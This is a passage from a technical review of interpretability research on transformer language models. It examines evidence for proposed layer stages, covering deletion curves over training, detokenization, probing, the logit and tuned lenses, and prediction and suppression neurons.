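The deletion curves behind the four stages come from finished models. In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) repeated the experiment at successive checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. At each checkpoint, they deleted each layer except the first and last, one at a time, and recorded top-1 disagreement, which is 100% minus top-1 agreement. Each result covers 4,608 predictions on fixed passages of text.

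They followed five training runs: OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, SmolLM2 1.7B and Pythia 1.4B. They used five checkpoints from each run, ranging from about 10% of the way through the training stage to its end. They ran three of the models on general text, mathematics and code, and the other two only on general text, giving 11 combinations of model and text. The table gives the median rank correlation between a model's deletion curves at two checkpoints. A correlation of 1 would mean the layers kept exactly the same order of sensitivity.

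| Checkpoints apart | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (first and last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation | 0.906 | 0.831 | 0.730 | 0.675 |

The order therefore persists, but less strongly as training continues, and the first-to-last correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.79. The amount of damage also changed. Average disagreement rose in eight of the combinations and fell in the three that involved OLMo-2 7B.

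The 20% of layers that changed most accounted for a median of 65.5% of the total change. Choosing and measuring layers on the same passages inflates this figure, so Tao and colleagues also chose the layers using half of the passages and measured their share on the other half. The share was then 51–54% for OLMo-2 1B and 77–87% for SmolLM2, compared with slightly over 20% for randomly chosen layers. Within each model, the changes on general text, maths and code closely matched one another.

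The least sensitive layers are the ones most likely to be called redundant, and membership in this group was less stable. Of the least sensitive fifth of layers at the first checkpoint, a median of only half were still in that group at the last. Some of this turnover is noise, because many of these layers have nearly equal scores.

### Matching the size of the perturbation

A deletion can become more harmful during training because the layer's update has grown or because the rest of the model has become more sensitive to its loss. Tao and colleagues separated these by comparing an early and a late checkpoint under perturbations of the same relative size. With RMS for the root mean square of a vector's entries, the relative size of a missing update is

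$$r_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{RMS}(u_\ell)}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_\ell) + 10^{-8}}$$

and the common target at each token and layer is

$$r^*(\gamma) = \gamma\,\min(r_\ell^{\text{early}}, r_\ell^{\text{late}}), \qquad \gamma \in \{0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1\}$$

They then removed only the fraction $r^*/r_\ell$ of the update. For example, if the update's relative size is 0.4 at the early checkpoint and 0.6 at the late one, $\gamma = 1$ sets the target $r^*$ at 0.4, so they would remove the whole update at the early checkpoint and two-thirds of it at the late one.

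They measured the response with Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two output distributions from their midpoint. It is zero when the distributions are identical and at most 0.693 nats. They applied the method to six separate training runs of Pythia-160M and one of OLMo-2 7B.

| | Pythia-160M, step 14,000 → 143,000 | OLMo-2 7B, 391 billion → 3.9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
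| Relative size of missing update | 0.395 → 0.593 | 0.3925 → 0.3915 |
| Response to matched perturbation | 0.0290 → 0.0264 | 0.0064 → 0.0062 |
| Response to full deletion | 0.0723 → 0.1216 | 0.0233 → 0.0180 |

In Pythia-160M, deletion became more harmful while the response to a perturbation of matched size fell by 9%, so the growth in the updates is the likelier reason for the extra damage. The 9% is an average over the four strengths. The response rose at $\gamma = 0.25$, showed no clear change at 0.5 and fell at 0.75 and 1, so we can't simply say that the later layers became less sensitive.

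OLMo-2 7B doesn't follow this pattern. Its updates kept the same average relative size, but the response to full deletion fell by 23% and the matched response by only about 3%. Neither average explains the 23% drop, possibly because matching always uses the smaller of the two sizes and so leaves out most of the effect of updates that were unusually large early on and later shrank. The result may also be specific to this one training run.

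A falling matched response could mean that later layers have learned to compensate for the specific missing update, or only that they dampen any perturbation of that size. For three layers in each model, Tao and colleagues tracked the perturbation to the final normalization. They compared it with two kinds of perturbation of the same length: random ones orthogonal to it, and the missing update from another position in the same text.

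Targeted compensation should shrink the real missing update more than it shrinks the two controls, random perturbations and borrowed updates. At the end of Pythia's training, the real update was about 3% smaller than the random perturbations but about 3% larger than the borrowed updates. Tao and colleagues had required in advance that it be roughly 5% smaller than both, and that the results pass several consistency checks. Neither checkpoint met this criterion, so they report no evidence of targeted compensation.

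This is compatible with the Hydra effect, because Tao and colleagues tracked the size of the whole perturbation, whereas McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of one token. A later layer could restore that logit while leaving most of the perturbation in place.

### What a flat stretch can mean

Suppose that deleting any one of layers 10 to 20 does little damage. The layers may be redundant, or they may form an ensemble, the explanation Lad and colleagues give for the later layers. They may also perform eleven different functions that other layers can compensate for, or add updates that are small relative to the residual stream. A flat stretch in the damage curve is consistent with all of these, so it isn't evidence that the layers share one function or belong to one stage.

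A boundary drawn where the damage crosses some threshold can also move during training just because the updates grow. Ranking the layers by damage is a safer basis than the amount of damage. But even that ranking describes only one moment of training, as does Garcia's gap between copying and swapping layers, which also changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Tao and colleagues left out the first and last layers, so their results don't show whether those layers are unusually sensitive throughout training.

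Before interpreting a deletion curve, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Measure the relative size of each layer's update at every position, and keep the spread as well as the average.
2. Remove a fraction of each update so that all layers receive a perturbation of the same relative size, at several strengths. If a layer's deletion is mild but its matched response is ordinary, a small update explains the result. Random perturbations of the same length show whether the direction matters.
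3. Measure the direct effect by subtracting the update from the final stream, with all later updates held at their intact values. Do this once with the original normalization divisor and once with a new one. If the direct effect is much larger than the effect of ordinary deletion, something offset the loss, and the two divisors show how much of it was rescaling.
4. Where later layers offset the loss, delete the layer again and freeze the later ones, one at a time, at their intact outputs to find which of them matter. Then vary the deleted layer's strength in small steps to see whether the opposition was already there.
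5. Repeat the measurements at an earlier checkpoint, if the developer has released one.

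## Testing the claims about early and middle layers: detokenization and feature engineering

A deletion curve shows where a model is fragile but not what its layers compute, so evidence for the first two stages has to come from other measurements. Lad and colleagues claim that the earliest layers join each token to its near neighbours, and that the next layers build features that depend on the wider context.

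### Joining the pieces of a word

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", neither of which has the meaning of the whole word. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can't represent the whole word before it reaches "tarian". If early layers detokenize, they should move information from "Liber" to the position of "tarian", and the vector there should then work like a vector for the whole word. They should also move more information between pieces of one word than between neighbouring words.

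Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic introduced the term "detokenization" in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022). According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), by Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, Elhage's group used it to describe how the first layers of their model mapped multi-token and compound words to a representation of meaning. The group had found early-layer neurons that became active at the last token of such words, of famous names and of LaTeX commands. They also found late-layer neurons that seemed to do the reverse. For example, one might be active on "st" and promote "rag", so that the model can write "straggler".

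In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Wes Gurnee (later a co-author of the four-stage proposal) and colleagues looked for similar neurons in Pythia models. They trained probes to recognize specific short sequences of tokens from the activity of MLP neurons. Some neurons responded to several unrelated sequences, such as "apple developer", "Bloomington" and "researchgate". A neuron like that can't identify a word by itself, so the model would have to combine many of them. These studies gave examples of detokenization but didn't show how common it is or whether later layers depend on it.

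### Attention to nearby tokens

Lad and colleagues first measured how much attention each layer of their GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models gave to nearby tokens. They averaged the attention weight on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens over all heads and positions. Attention was strongly concentrated on nearby tokens in early layers, and this concentration weakened with depth.

Detokenization predicts this pattern, but so does any account in which early layers collect nearby context, since adjacent words also matter for grammar and the meaning of phrases. The measure is also relative, because each head's weights add up to one. If deeper heads put more weight on the first token of the text, for example, their share for nearby tokens falls even if nothing else changes. A large weight also has little effect if the vector the head copies is small or later layers don't use it.

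In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) distinguished joining the pieces of a word from a general tendency to attend to neighbouring tokens. They took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text and measured how strongly the second token attended to the first in Llama2-7B, compared with how strongly single-token words attended to the token before them. In both cases, attention started high and dropped after the first two or three layers. But the split words had a much higher initial peak, and in later layers their attention to the previous token fell below that of single-token words, a difference that a general preference for neighbours doesn't explain.

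Lad and colleagues also looked for individual attention heads that join tokens into words, which Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita had named "subjoiner" heads in 2024. They tested 16-token sequences, half of which ended in a four-token word such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate". In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 of layer 2 attended from the last token of the word mainly to its first token, and less to the tokens in between. It did not do this in the other sequences.

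This head behaves as a joining head should, but the test does not establish Lad and colleagues' claim that such heads "contribute solely" to building multi-token words. To show that the head does nothing else, they would need to examine it on all kinds of ordinary text. They would also need to remove it and check that the model then handles long words worse.

### Moving a word from one run to another

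The most direct evidence comes from changing what one position receives. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used words that a tokenizer stores as a single token but that can also be written as several. "Poor" is one token in Llama2-7B, but a researcher can feed the model "po" and "or" instead. They used the intact word as the standard, measuring success by the cosine similarity between the residual stream at the last piece of the split word and the residual stream at the single token, both taken near the end of the model.

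The model's top next token matched the one for the intact word more often when the similarity was high. It matched 78% of the time in the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth. The result can also depend on where the word is split. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted words such as "technology", much as it does after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word.

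Busigin and Pinter then used activation patching. They ran the model on one split word, saved one sublayer's output at the word's last piece, and inserted it into a run on another word. They paired words whose pieces the model joined well with words whose pieces it joined badly, and measured how far the second run moved towards the first word. A score of 0% means no movement, and 100% means the altered run ended as close to the first word as the first word's own split run did.

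| | Pairs with the same last piece | Pairs with the same first piece |
|---|---|---|
| Example | po-or into err-or | fo-lder into fo-od |
| Attention output of the second layer | 53% | 1% |
| MLP output | at most 28%, in the third layer | 53%, in the second layer |

In the first column, the position of "or" starts out the same in both runs, so the information that distinguishes "poor" from "error" must come through attention. Inserting a single attention output from the second layer covered about half the distance. In the second column, both words start with "fo", so the attention output is nearly the same in both runs. Inserting it had almost no effect, while inserting the MLP output had a much larger one. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the earlier piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. However, the last piece differs between "folder" and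 "food", and the MLP's output also reflects that piece on its own, so the 53% for the MLP doesn't measure combination alone.

They also checked whether this attention is specific to words. Copying the second layer's attention output between ordinary two-word phrases with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", closed only 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. This supports a special role in joining the pieces of a word, but it is an easy control because "the" and "a" hardly affect what "cat" means. Phrases such as "hot dog", where the first word changes the sense of the second, would be a harder control. They also matter because the stage, as Lad and colleagues define it, includes names and other groups of words.

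Both parts of the mechanism appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. In longer words, the middle tokens pass information along. When the researchers corrupted all the middle positions of five-token words at one layer, similarity to the intact word fell by up to 21%.

### Words with no token of their own

Tests that artificially split single-token words leave out the words that most need joining, such as rare words, technical terms and names, because these have no single token to compare against. To test such words, Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece of a multi-token word after a middle layer and inserted it as if it were a single input token in the prompt "Repeat this word twice". Llama2-7B wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases when the vector came from layers 5 to 7, even though it had never received such a vector as an input. For 22.6% of the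 words, no layer's vector worked.

In a second test, Kaplan and colleagues asked whether the model treats real words differently from strings of pieces that only look like words. They made these nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping word beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. A classifier then labelled each vector as word or nonword based on its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Using the last piece's vector, its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and reached 89% at layer 13. Using the second-to-last piece's vector in longer words, its accuracy never rose above 61%. If it had been detecting pieces that often occur together, accuracy would have risen there too, so it was mostly detecting complete words.

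These results show that a representation of the word exists. To test whether the model uses it, Kaplan and colleagues split country names into two pieces and asked the model for each country's capital. At the last piece, they cancelled the MLP updates that pointed to the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers.

| Country name in the prompt | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Single token | 95% |
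| Two pieces | 88% |
| Two pieces, same number of random MLP updates removed | 74% |
| Two pieces, updates matching the country's name removed | 41% |

The drop to 41% is good evidence that the joined word matters to the answer. The same kind of removal also cut the share of recognizable words from 85% to 18%, but this result is less informative because the researchers used one decoding method both to choose the updates and to measure the loss, which made a large drop likely. The capitals test avoids this problem, but its chosen updates may have been larger than the random ones, so matching their size would make the comparison fairer.

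### What happens to the pieces

If a word's last token position comes to represent the whole word, the model may no longer need to keep information about the separate tokens there. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) with linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. For each layer, they trained separate probes on a random sample of text from the Pile to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token.

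On most tokens, the probes could still predict the current and previous tokens well into the model. On the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. The probes soon could not recover "Star", or even "Wars" itself, from the vector at "Wars". Tokens earlier in a name didn't show this effect. Feucht and colleagues call it erasure and take it as a sign of a process that forms words and names.

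"Erasure" is a misleading name if it suggests that the information is gone. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, the same Llama 2 model could still write out most multi-token words piece by piece from vectors at layers 5 to 7. A model that has recognized "northeastern" can work out its pieces from the word. A more careful interpretation is that the probe can no longer read the tokens in the form it learned from general text, because the model now encodes them through the word as a whole.

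The effect also holds only on average. Feucht and colleagues used it to find words in 500 Wikipedia articles by searching for sequences whose tokens became harder to read between layers 1 and 9. For Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of the sequences they found were multi-token words or named entities, but these included less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the sequences were words or entities. That model's vocabulary is four times larger, so it splits fewer words, and many of its high-scoring sequences were longer expressions such as "gold medalists".

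### How many layers the joining takes

Kaplan and colleagues used the 32-layer Llama2-7B, and Busigin and Pinter used it for their main experiments, so depths in the two studies are directly comparable. The layer numbers follow each study's own numbering, except in the first two rows, where numbering starts at 1.

| Sign of detokenization in Llama2-7B | Depth |
|---|---|
| Attention output with the largest effect on word identity | second layer |
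| Last position holds enough to close 80% of the gap (two pieces) | third layer |
| Model can repeat a multi-token word from its vector | best at layers 5 to 7 |
| Words and nonwords easiest to tell apart | layer 13 |
| Vector of a split word most often closest to the word's own input embedding | layer 15 |

The results range from the start of the model to nearly its middle because the tests measure different things. Patching shows when the information has arrived, since the remaining layers can finish processing it. Comparison with the input embeddings requires the vector to resemble the model's own token for the word, which may happen much later or not at all. Detokenization clearly begins early in this model, but its end depends on the test. According to the last two rows, it is still under way at depths that Lad and colleagues assign to feature engineering.

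The depth also varies between models. Busigin and Pinter found that the last position held enough information within 1 to 5 layers in models that encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares (RoPE, used by Llama and Pythia). It took 5 to 10 layers in models that add a learned vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does. They suggest, but didn't test, that a RoPE head can pick out the previous token in one step, while GPT-2 first has to compute from two absolute positions which tokens are adjacent. Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2's weights complicates this explanation slightly, because it shows that the first layer already favours nearby tokens. However, a general preference for nearby tokens is weaker than the ability to select exactly the previous one.

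### What collapses when the first layer is missing

Lad and colleagues give two accounts of the first layer. Their overview of the stages lists catastrophic sensitivity to deletion as a sign of detokenization. Elsewhere they call the first layer an extension of the embedding, describe it as "only a function of the current token", and say that the model joins nearby tokens immediately after it. If the second account is right, the damage from deleting the first layer can't show that this layer joins tokens, because it uses only one.

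The quoted statement is wrong as a description of the architecture, because attention in the first layer can read all earlier tokens, as it can in any other layer. The statement is exactly true only at the first position of a text. At later positions, it could be approximately true if the heads attended mostly to the current token or if what they copied from earlier tokens made little difference.

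Kamoda and colleagues calculated first-layer attention scores in the 12-layer GPT-2 directly from its weights. GPT-2's embedding is a token vector plus a position vector, so a score that compares two positions splits into separate terms for the tokens, the positions and their combinations. In the token term, two of the twelve heads scored " sap" highest for "iens", as in "sapiens", and one of those two also scored "Liber" highest for "tarian". The head that best separated matching pieces from other tokens reached 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The position terms favoured nearby tokens. GPT-2's first-layer weights therefore favour attention to other pieces of the same word, but weights alone can't show how much the copied information affects the result.

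In Llama2-7B, by contrast, Busigin and Pinter found that patching first-layer outputs at the last piece had no effect when only the earlier piece differed. In this respect, the first layer behaves as if it had access only to the current token. Its MLP still matters for split words, since removing its output at the last piece did about as much damage as removing the second layer's. A layer can be needed for joining the pieces of a word because it prepares each token, even if it doesn't join them itself.

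These differences between models make detokenization a poor explanation of the collapse. If losing detokenization caused it, the most damaging deletion should be near the second layer in a model like Llama2-7B, and the damage should be spread over several layers in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues instead found that deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Also, most tokens in ordinary English text are whole words or the first pieces of words, with no earlier piece to join, so a failure limited to joining would leave many predictions reasonably accurate.

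A simpler explanation is the general problem with zero ablation: the later layers received inputs unlike any in their training. Lad and colleagues mention this themselves when they write that the deletion throws the network "off distribution". The two explanations could be separated by splitting the first layer's update into a part that depends only on the current token and a remainder:

$$u_1(i) = \bar u_1[t_i] + c_i$$

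Here $\bar u_1[t]$ is the average update over many texts at positions where the token is $t$, and $c_i$ is what the context adds. For GPT-2, the average would also have to depend on position. A researcher can then run the model with $c_i$ removed, which turns the first layer into a lookup table. If predictions stay mostly intact, the collapse came from losing the lookup table, and the layer is an extended embedding. If they fail mainly at the later pieces of split words, the first layer was joining the pieces into words. If they fail everywhere, it was supplying more general context.

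### Looking for features that depend on context

Deletion curves help even less with the second stage, because feature engineering and prediction ensembling both lie in the robust middle of the model. Lad and colleagues propose that feature engineering shows up as rising probe accuracy and a larger effect in patching experiments, at depths where the logit lens still gives only vague predictions of the next token.

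Lad and colleagues ran their own probing experiment using the Word-in-Context (WiC) task. Each item has two sentences that contain the same word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same sense in both. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the target word. In all the model families, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. They take this as evidence that features of meaning are easiest to read in the middle layers.

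The peak is only about 0.60 to 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe that knew the answer to a quarter of the items and guessed the rest would score

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

so these scores are equivalent to knowing between a fifth and about a quarter of the answers. The exact layer of the peak is also uncertain. WiC's development set has 638 items, and a score of 0.62 on that many has a standard error of about 0.02. Choosing the best of 30 or so layers pushes the highest score up a little further. Scores at neighbouring layers use the same items, so the general rise and fall across many models is more credible than any one peak.

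Some of the weakness may come from the test rather than the models. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't reflect the word "river". When the clue comes after the target word, no layer can use it at the target word's position.

A linear probe is also badly suited to judging whether two things are the same. Suppose the model encodes the sense of "bank" perfectly, as $s = +1$ for money and $s = -1$ for rivers. The correct answer for two sentences depends on the product $s_1 s_2$. If the probe receives both vectors side by side, it can only calculate

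$$w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + b$$

When all four combinations are equally common, neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$ correlates with the answer, and ordinary training would set both weights to zero. Adding $|s_1 - s_2|$ as an input would solve the task completely. The score therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter combines the two vectors.

The most useful baseline is the probe's score on the embeddings, not 0.5. In the embeddings, the two occurrences of "bank" have the same token vector, so the probe can use only differences between words, such as some words having more pairs with the same sense. Any gain over that score requires context. A replication could also train the probe on shuffled answers, as Busigin and Pinter did with theirs, to check that its score falls to chance.

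A study of five large language models by Emily Cheng and colleagues, summarized in *Transformer Stages* (Kowshik and Loftus, 2024), gives broader support for a change in the middle layers. The study estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's vectors, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary from one text to another. The vectors had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only around ten, with a peak in the middle layers. Around the peak, probes recovered grammar and meaning better and surface properties of the text worse. The peak was missing in untrained models and on random text, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

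Cheng and colleagues' result fits a stage that turns words into more abstract features, and it also fits a gradual process that peaks near the middle layers. The peak shows that the layers differ, but neither that study nor the WiC probe shows an abrupt change in the kind of work the layers do.

### What a rise and fall in probe accuracy can date

It is tempting to interpret the rise of a probe's accuracy as the creation of a feature and the decline as its end. The rise can't mean that the information is new to the model. Let $H_\ell$ stand for the vectors at all positions after layer $\ell$, and $Y$ for the property of interest. Each layer calculates its output from the previous vectors alone, without another look at the text, so

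$$I(Y; H_\ell) \le I(Y; H_{\ell-1})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The model as a whole can only lose information about the text with depth. At a single position, information can increase, because attention brings it in from elsewhere. It can also become easier to read, as when an MLP computes the product of two numbers that were already there. A rise in linear probe accuracy could reflect either process.

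A decline doesn't show that the model has removed the feature. Suppose a layer writes +1 or −1 in some direction and no later layer changes it, but other updates add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the same direction. The best threshold then classifies the feature correctly with probability $\Phi(1/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Noise in the feature's direction | Probe accuracy |
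|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 60% |

The probe's accuracy falls by 24 points while the feature itself stays exactly as the layer wrote it.

A probe can also fail because the model has started to encode the same property in another way. Busigin and Pinter trained a simple probe to predict from an early layer whether the model would successfully join a split word. They trained one version on words without context and another on words in Wikipedia sentences, then applied both to words in sentences. In Llama2-7B, both worked well in the third layer, where the first scored 0.91 on new words. In deeper layers, the probe trained without context did much worse than the one trained on sentences. A researcher with only the first probe might have wrongly concluded that the information had disappeared.

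### Readable information and used information

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the residual stream at "bank" contains a number that distinguishes money from rivers, but no later layer uses it. The probe would succeed, even though changing the number would not affect the model's output. The number could be a by-product of another calculation, or it could be correlated with something the model does use.

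Testing whether the model uses this information requires an intervention. For WiC, a researcher could find the direction that separates the two senses of "bank" in a middle layer, reverse the vector's component along it, and check whether the model's next words shift from rivers to money. Random changes of the same length would serve as a control. If the reversal shifted the output as expected, and did so much more than the random changes, the feature would be in use. If nothing happened, the model might still use the feature, because there could be a second copy elsewhere or later layers could have restored it. Lad and colleagues report no such intervention for WiC, so their curve supports the claim that the middle layers contain information about word sense, but not the claim that those layers' function is to build it.

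The capitals experiment comes closer to such a test, because the researchers removed the updates that matched the country's name and observed the effect on a different task. This is one reason the evidence is stronger for detokenization than for feature engineering.

### Facts in the middle layers

For interventions on middle layers, Lad and colleagues rely on earlier research on factual recall. The best-known study is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and others. They added noise to the name of a subject, such as the Space Needle, until the model no longer completed a fact about it correctly. They then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring MLP outputs in middle layers at the last token of the name did much to bring back the correct answer. They also changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such MLP, and the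 view that middle MLPs store facts became widespread.

In 2023, Mor Geva and others described a related process in which the model collects information about a subject at the last token of its name, starting in the early layers. Detokenization should assemble the name at the same token, which makes the restoration experiments harder to interpret. Restoring the stream at the end of "Space Needle" brings back both the assembled name and any facts attached to it. Recovery at that point shows that the subject's identity is present, but later layers may still look up the city from the name.

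Successful editing is also weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. Peter Hase and others reported in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layer where restoration located a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and that editing other layers could work just as well. Changing an MLP's weights can add a new answer that overrides the old one, wherever the old one came from. Middle MLPs may still hold facts, but successful editing isn't a reason to think so.

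A study by Francesco Ortu and others, also summarized by Kowshik and Loftus, shows that later processing can still change a model's answer after it has retrieved a fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B prompts containing a false statement that conflicted with a fact the models had learned in training. Attention in later layers did more than MLPs to determine which answer the models gave, and it mostly favoured the false one. By strengthening only two or three entries in the attention matrix, the researchers raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. They added no facts to the models, so the correct answer must already have been available in many of the cases where the models had given the false one.

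## Testing the claims about late layers: prediction ensembling and residual sharpening

Late layers are easier to check than middle ones because their output goes through little further processing before the model maps it to token predictions. Lad and colleagues place two stages in these layers. Prediction ensembling turns features into candidate next tokens, and residual sharpening suppresses features that only add noise. Much of the evidence for both stages comes from counting two kinds of neuron.

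### Sorting neurons by the tokens they affect

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the fixed vector that each MLP neuron writes to the residual stream with every column of the unembedding matrix. The comparison gives one number $e_v$ for each token $v$, which shows how strongly an active neuron raises or lowers that token's logit. They described the shape of this long list with two statistics. With $\mu$ for the mean and $s$ for the standard deviation over the vocabulary,

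$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_v-\mu)^3]}{s^3}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_v-\mu)^4]}{s^4}$$

High kurtosis means that a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues call such a neuron a prediction neuron if the skew is positive, meaning it raises those few tokens, and a suppression neuron if the skew is negative, meaning it lowers them. A third type, the partition neuron, raises one large group of tokens and lowers the others.

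Here are three invented neurons in a model with only five tokens:

| Neuron | "1970" | "the" | "cat" | "(" | "runs" | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Suppression | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 3.25 |
| Partition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 1.17 |

With five tokens, kurtosis can't exceed 3.25. In GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, a neuron that raised 300 tokens equally and didn't change the rest would have a kurtosis of about 165, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The real neurons are often easy to interpret. One of them raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

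The method uses only the weights, so it shows how a neuron can affect the output but not how often it does. It also works less well for some newer models. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, a neuron's activation is almost never far below zero, so a prediction neuron can only promote its tokens. Llama and Qwen models have gated MLPs, which multiply two inputs, and the product can be strongly negative. When it is, a "prediction" neuron lowers the logits of the tokens it is supposed to promote. The two counts for the five Llama and Qwen models in the study by Lad and colleagues are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sign of each neuron's activations.

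### Where these neurons occur

Gurnee and colleagues examined five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points. In all five, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about halfway through the layers, until suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them near the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which could have produced the pattern artificially, so they repeated the count on five Pythia models, which use separate matrices. The result was largely the same.

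Lad and colleagues applied the method to their own models. Prediction neurons were densest about 85% of the way through, around layer 27 of 32, and suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. Both kinds were most common in Phi models, where prediction neurons made up roughly 15% of a layer's neurons and suppression neurons 25%. So even in the layers with the most of these neurons, most neurons belong to neither class.

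Two other studies find prediction and suppression neurons in similar places. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that they tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a gated model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) covers models that run one block of layers several times, then a closing section once. In most of these models, the neurons are in the closing section, but in Ouro they are in the repeated block. The study points out that a count based on weights is the same on every pass, so in Ouro it can't show whether early and late passes do different work.

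### When a prediction becomes readable

Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens to get a provisional prediction after every layer. The KL divergence between the provisional and final predictions stays high through the early and middle layers and falls in the second half, as prediction neurons become more common. (The early and middle values are described as low in one sentence of the 2025 version, but the graph beside it shows they are high.) The entropy of the provisional predictions also generally decreases towards the end. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first half of the model builds features without yet using them to predict a specific token.

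The neuron counts and the logit lens aren't independent evidence for this, because both use the unembedding matrix. If middle layers hold a prediction in a form that doesn't affect the matrix's output, the lens will show no prediction, and the neurons that write it won't count as prediction neurons. Suppose the stream after layer 10 already determines whether the next word is "cat" or "dog", stored as +1 or −1 in its first number. The unembedding matrix uses only the second number, and layer 20 copies the value there. From layer 10 to layer 19, the logit lens gives the two words equal probability, with a full bit of entropy, even though the stream already determines which word comes next.

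*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* measures one part of this problem, the logit lens's bias toward particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over all positions, for both the logit lens and the final output. Without bias, the two averages would match. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest Pythia model they used and the 12-billion-parameter one differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token.

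A bias of this size puts a floor under the curve. The average divergence over positions can never be smaller than the divergence between the averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p_x \,\|\, q_x)\big] \;\ge\; D\big(\mathbb{E}_x[p_x] \,\|\, \mathbb{E}_x[q_x]\big)$$

where $p_x$ is the final prediction at position $x$ and $q_x$ is the lens's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL curve would therefore stay above 4 bits in most layers however much the stream revealed about the next token. GPT-Neo isn't one of the models in the four-stage study, and the logit lens works better on GPT-2, but anyone who uses the curve to date a stage should measure the bias too.

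The tuned lens corrects the reading with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

The constant stands in for what later layers add on average. The matrix converts the layer's encoding into the one that the output map uses. In the cat-and-dog example, it would move the first number into the second position. Belrose and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reproduce its final output as closely as possible. The resulting predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens and tended to approach the final output smoothly from layer to layer. A correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on its neighbours, which suggests that the encoding mostly changes gradually.

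This smooth approach fits iterative inference better than it fits a first half with little progress towards a prediction. But the tuned lens can make the opposite error and overstate early progress, because it learns to predict the final output from anything in the stream that correlates with it. If an early layer holds little more than the current token "Los", the lens can learn to predict "Angeles", although no layer of the model has yet produced that prediction. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the directions that most influenced the tuned lens. Those directions also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

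The tuned lens therefore shows when a simple conversion can recover a prediction from the stream, while the logit lens shows when the prediction is in the form that the output map uses. The curves from Lad and colleagues support the claim that predictions take on this output form in the second half of the model, but they don't show that the model starts predicting there.

### Whether the neurons form an ensemble

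Gurnee and colleagues proposed that prediction and suppression neurons form an ensemble, which gives a better estimate than any single neuron because their separate errors partly cancel. They had found many neurons of both kinds for the same class of tokens. They had also found that suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the class they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years tends to be active just before "1970". They inferred that such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain.

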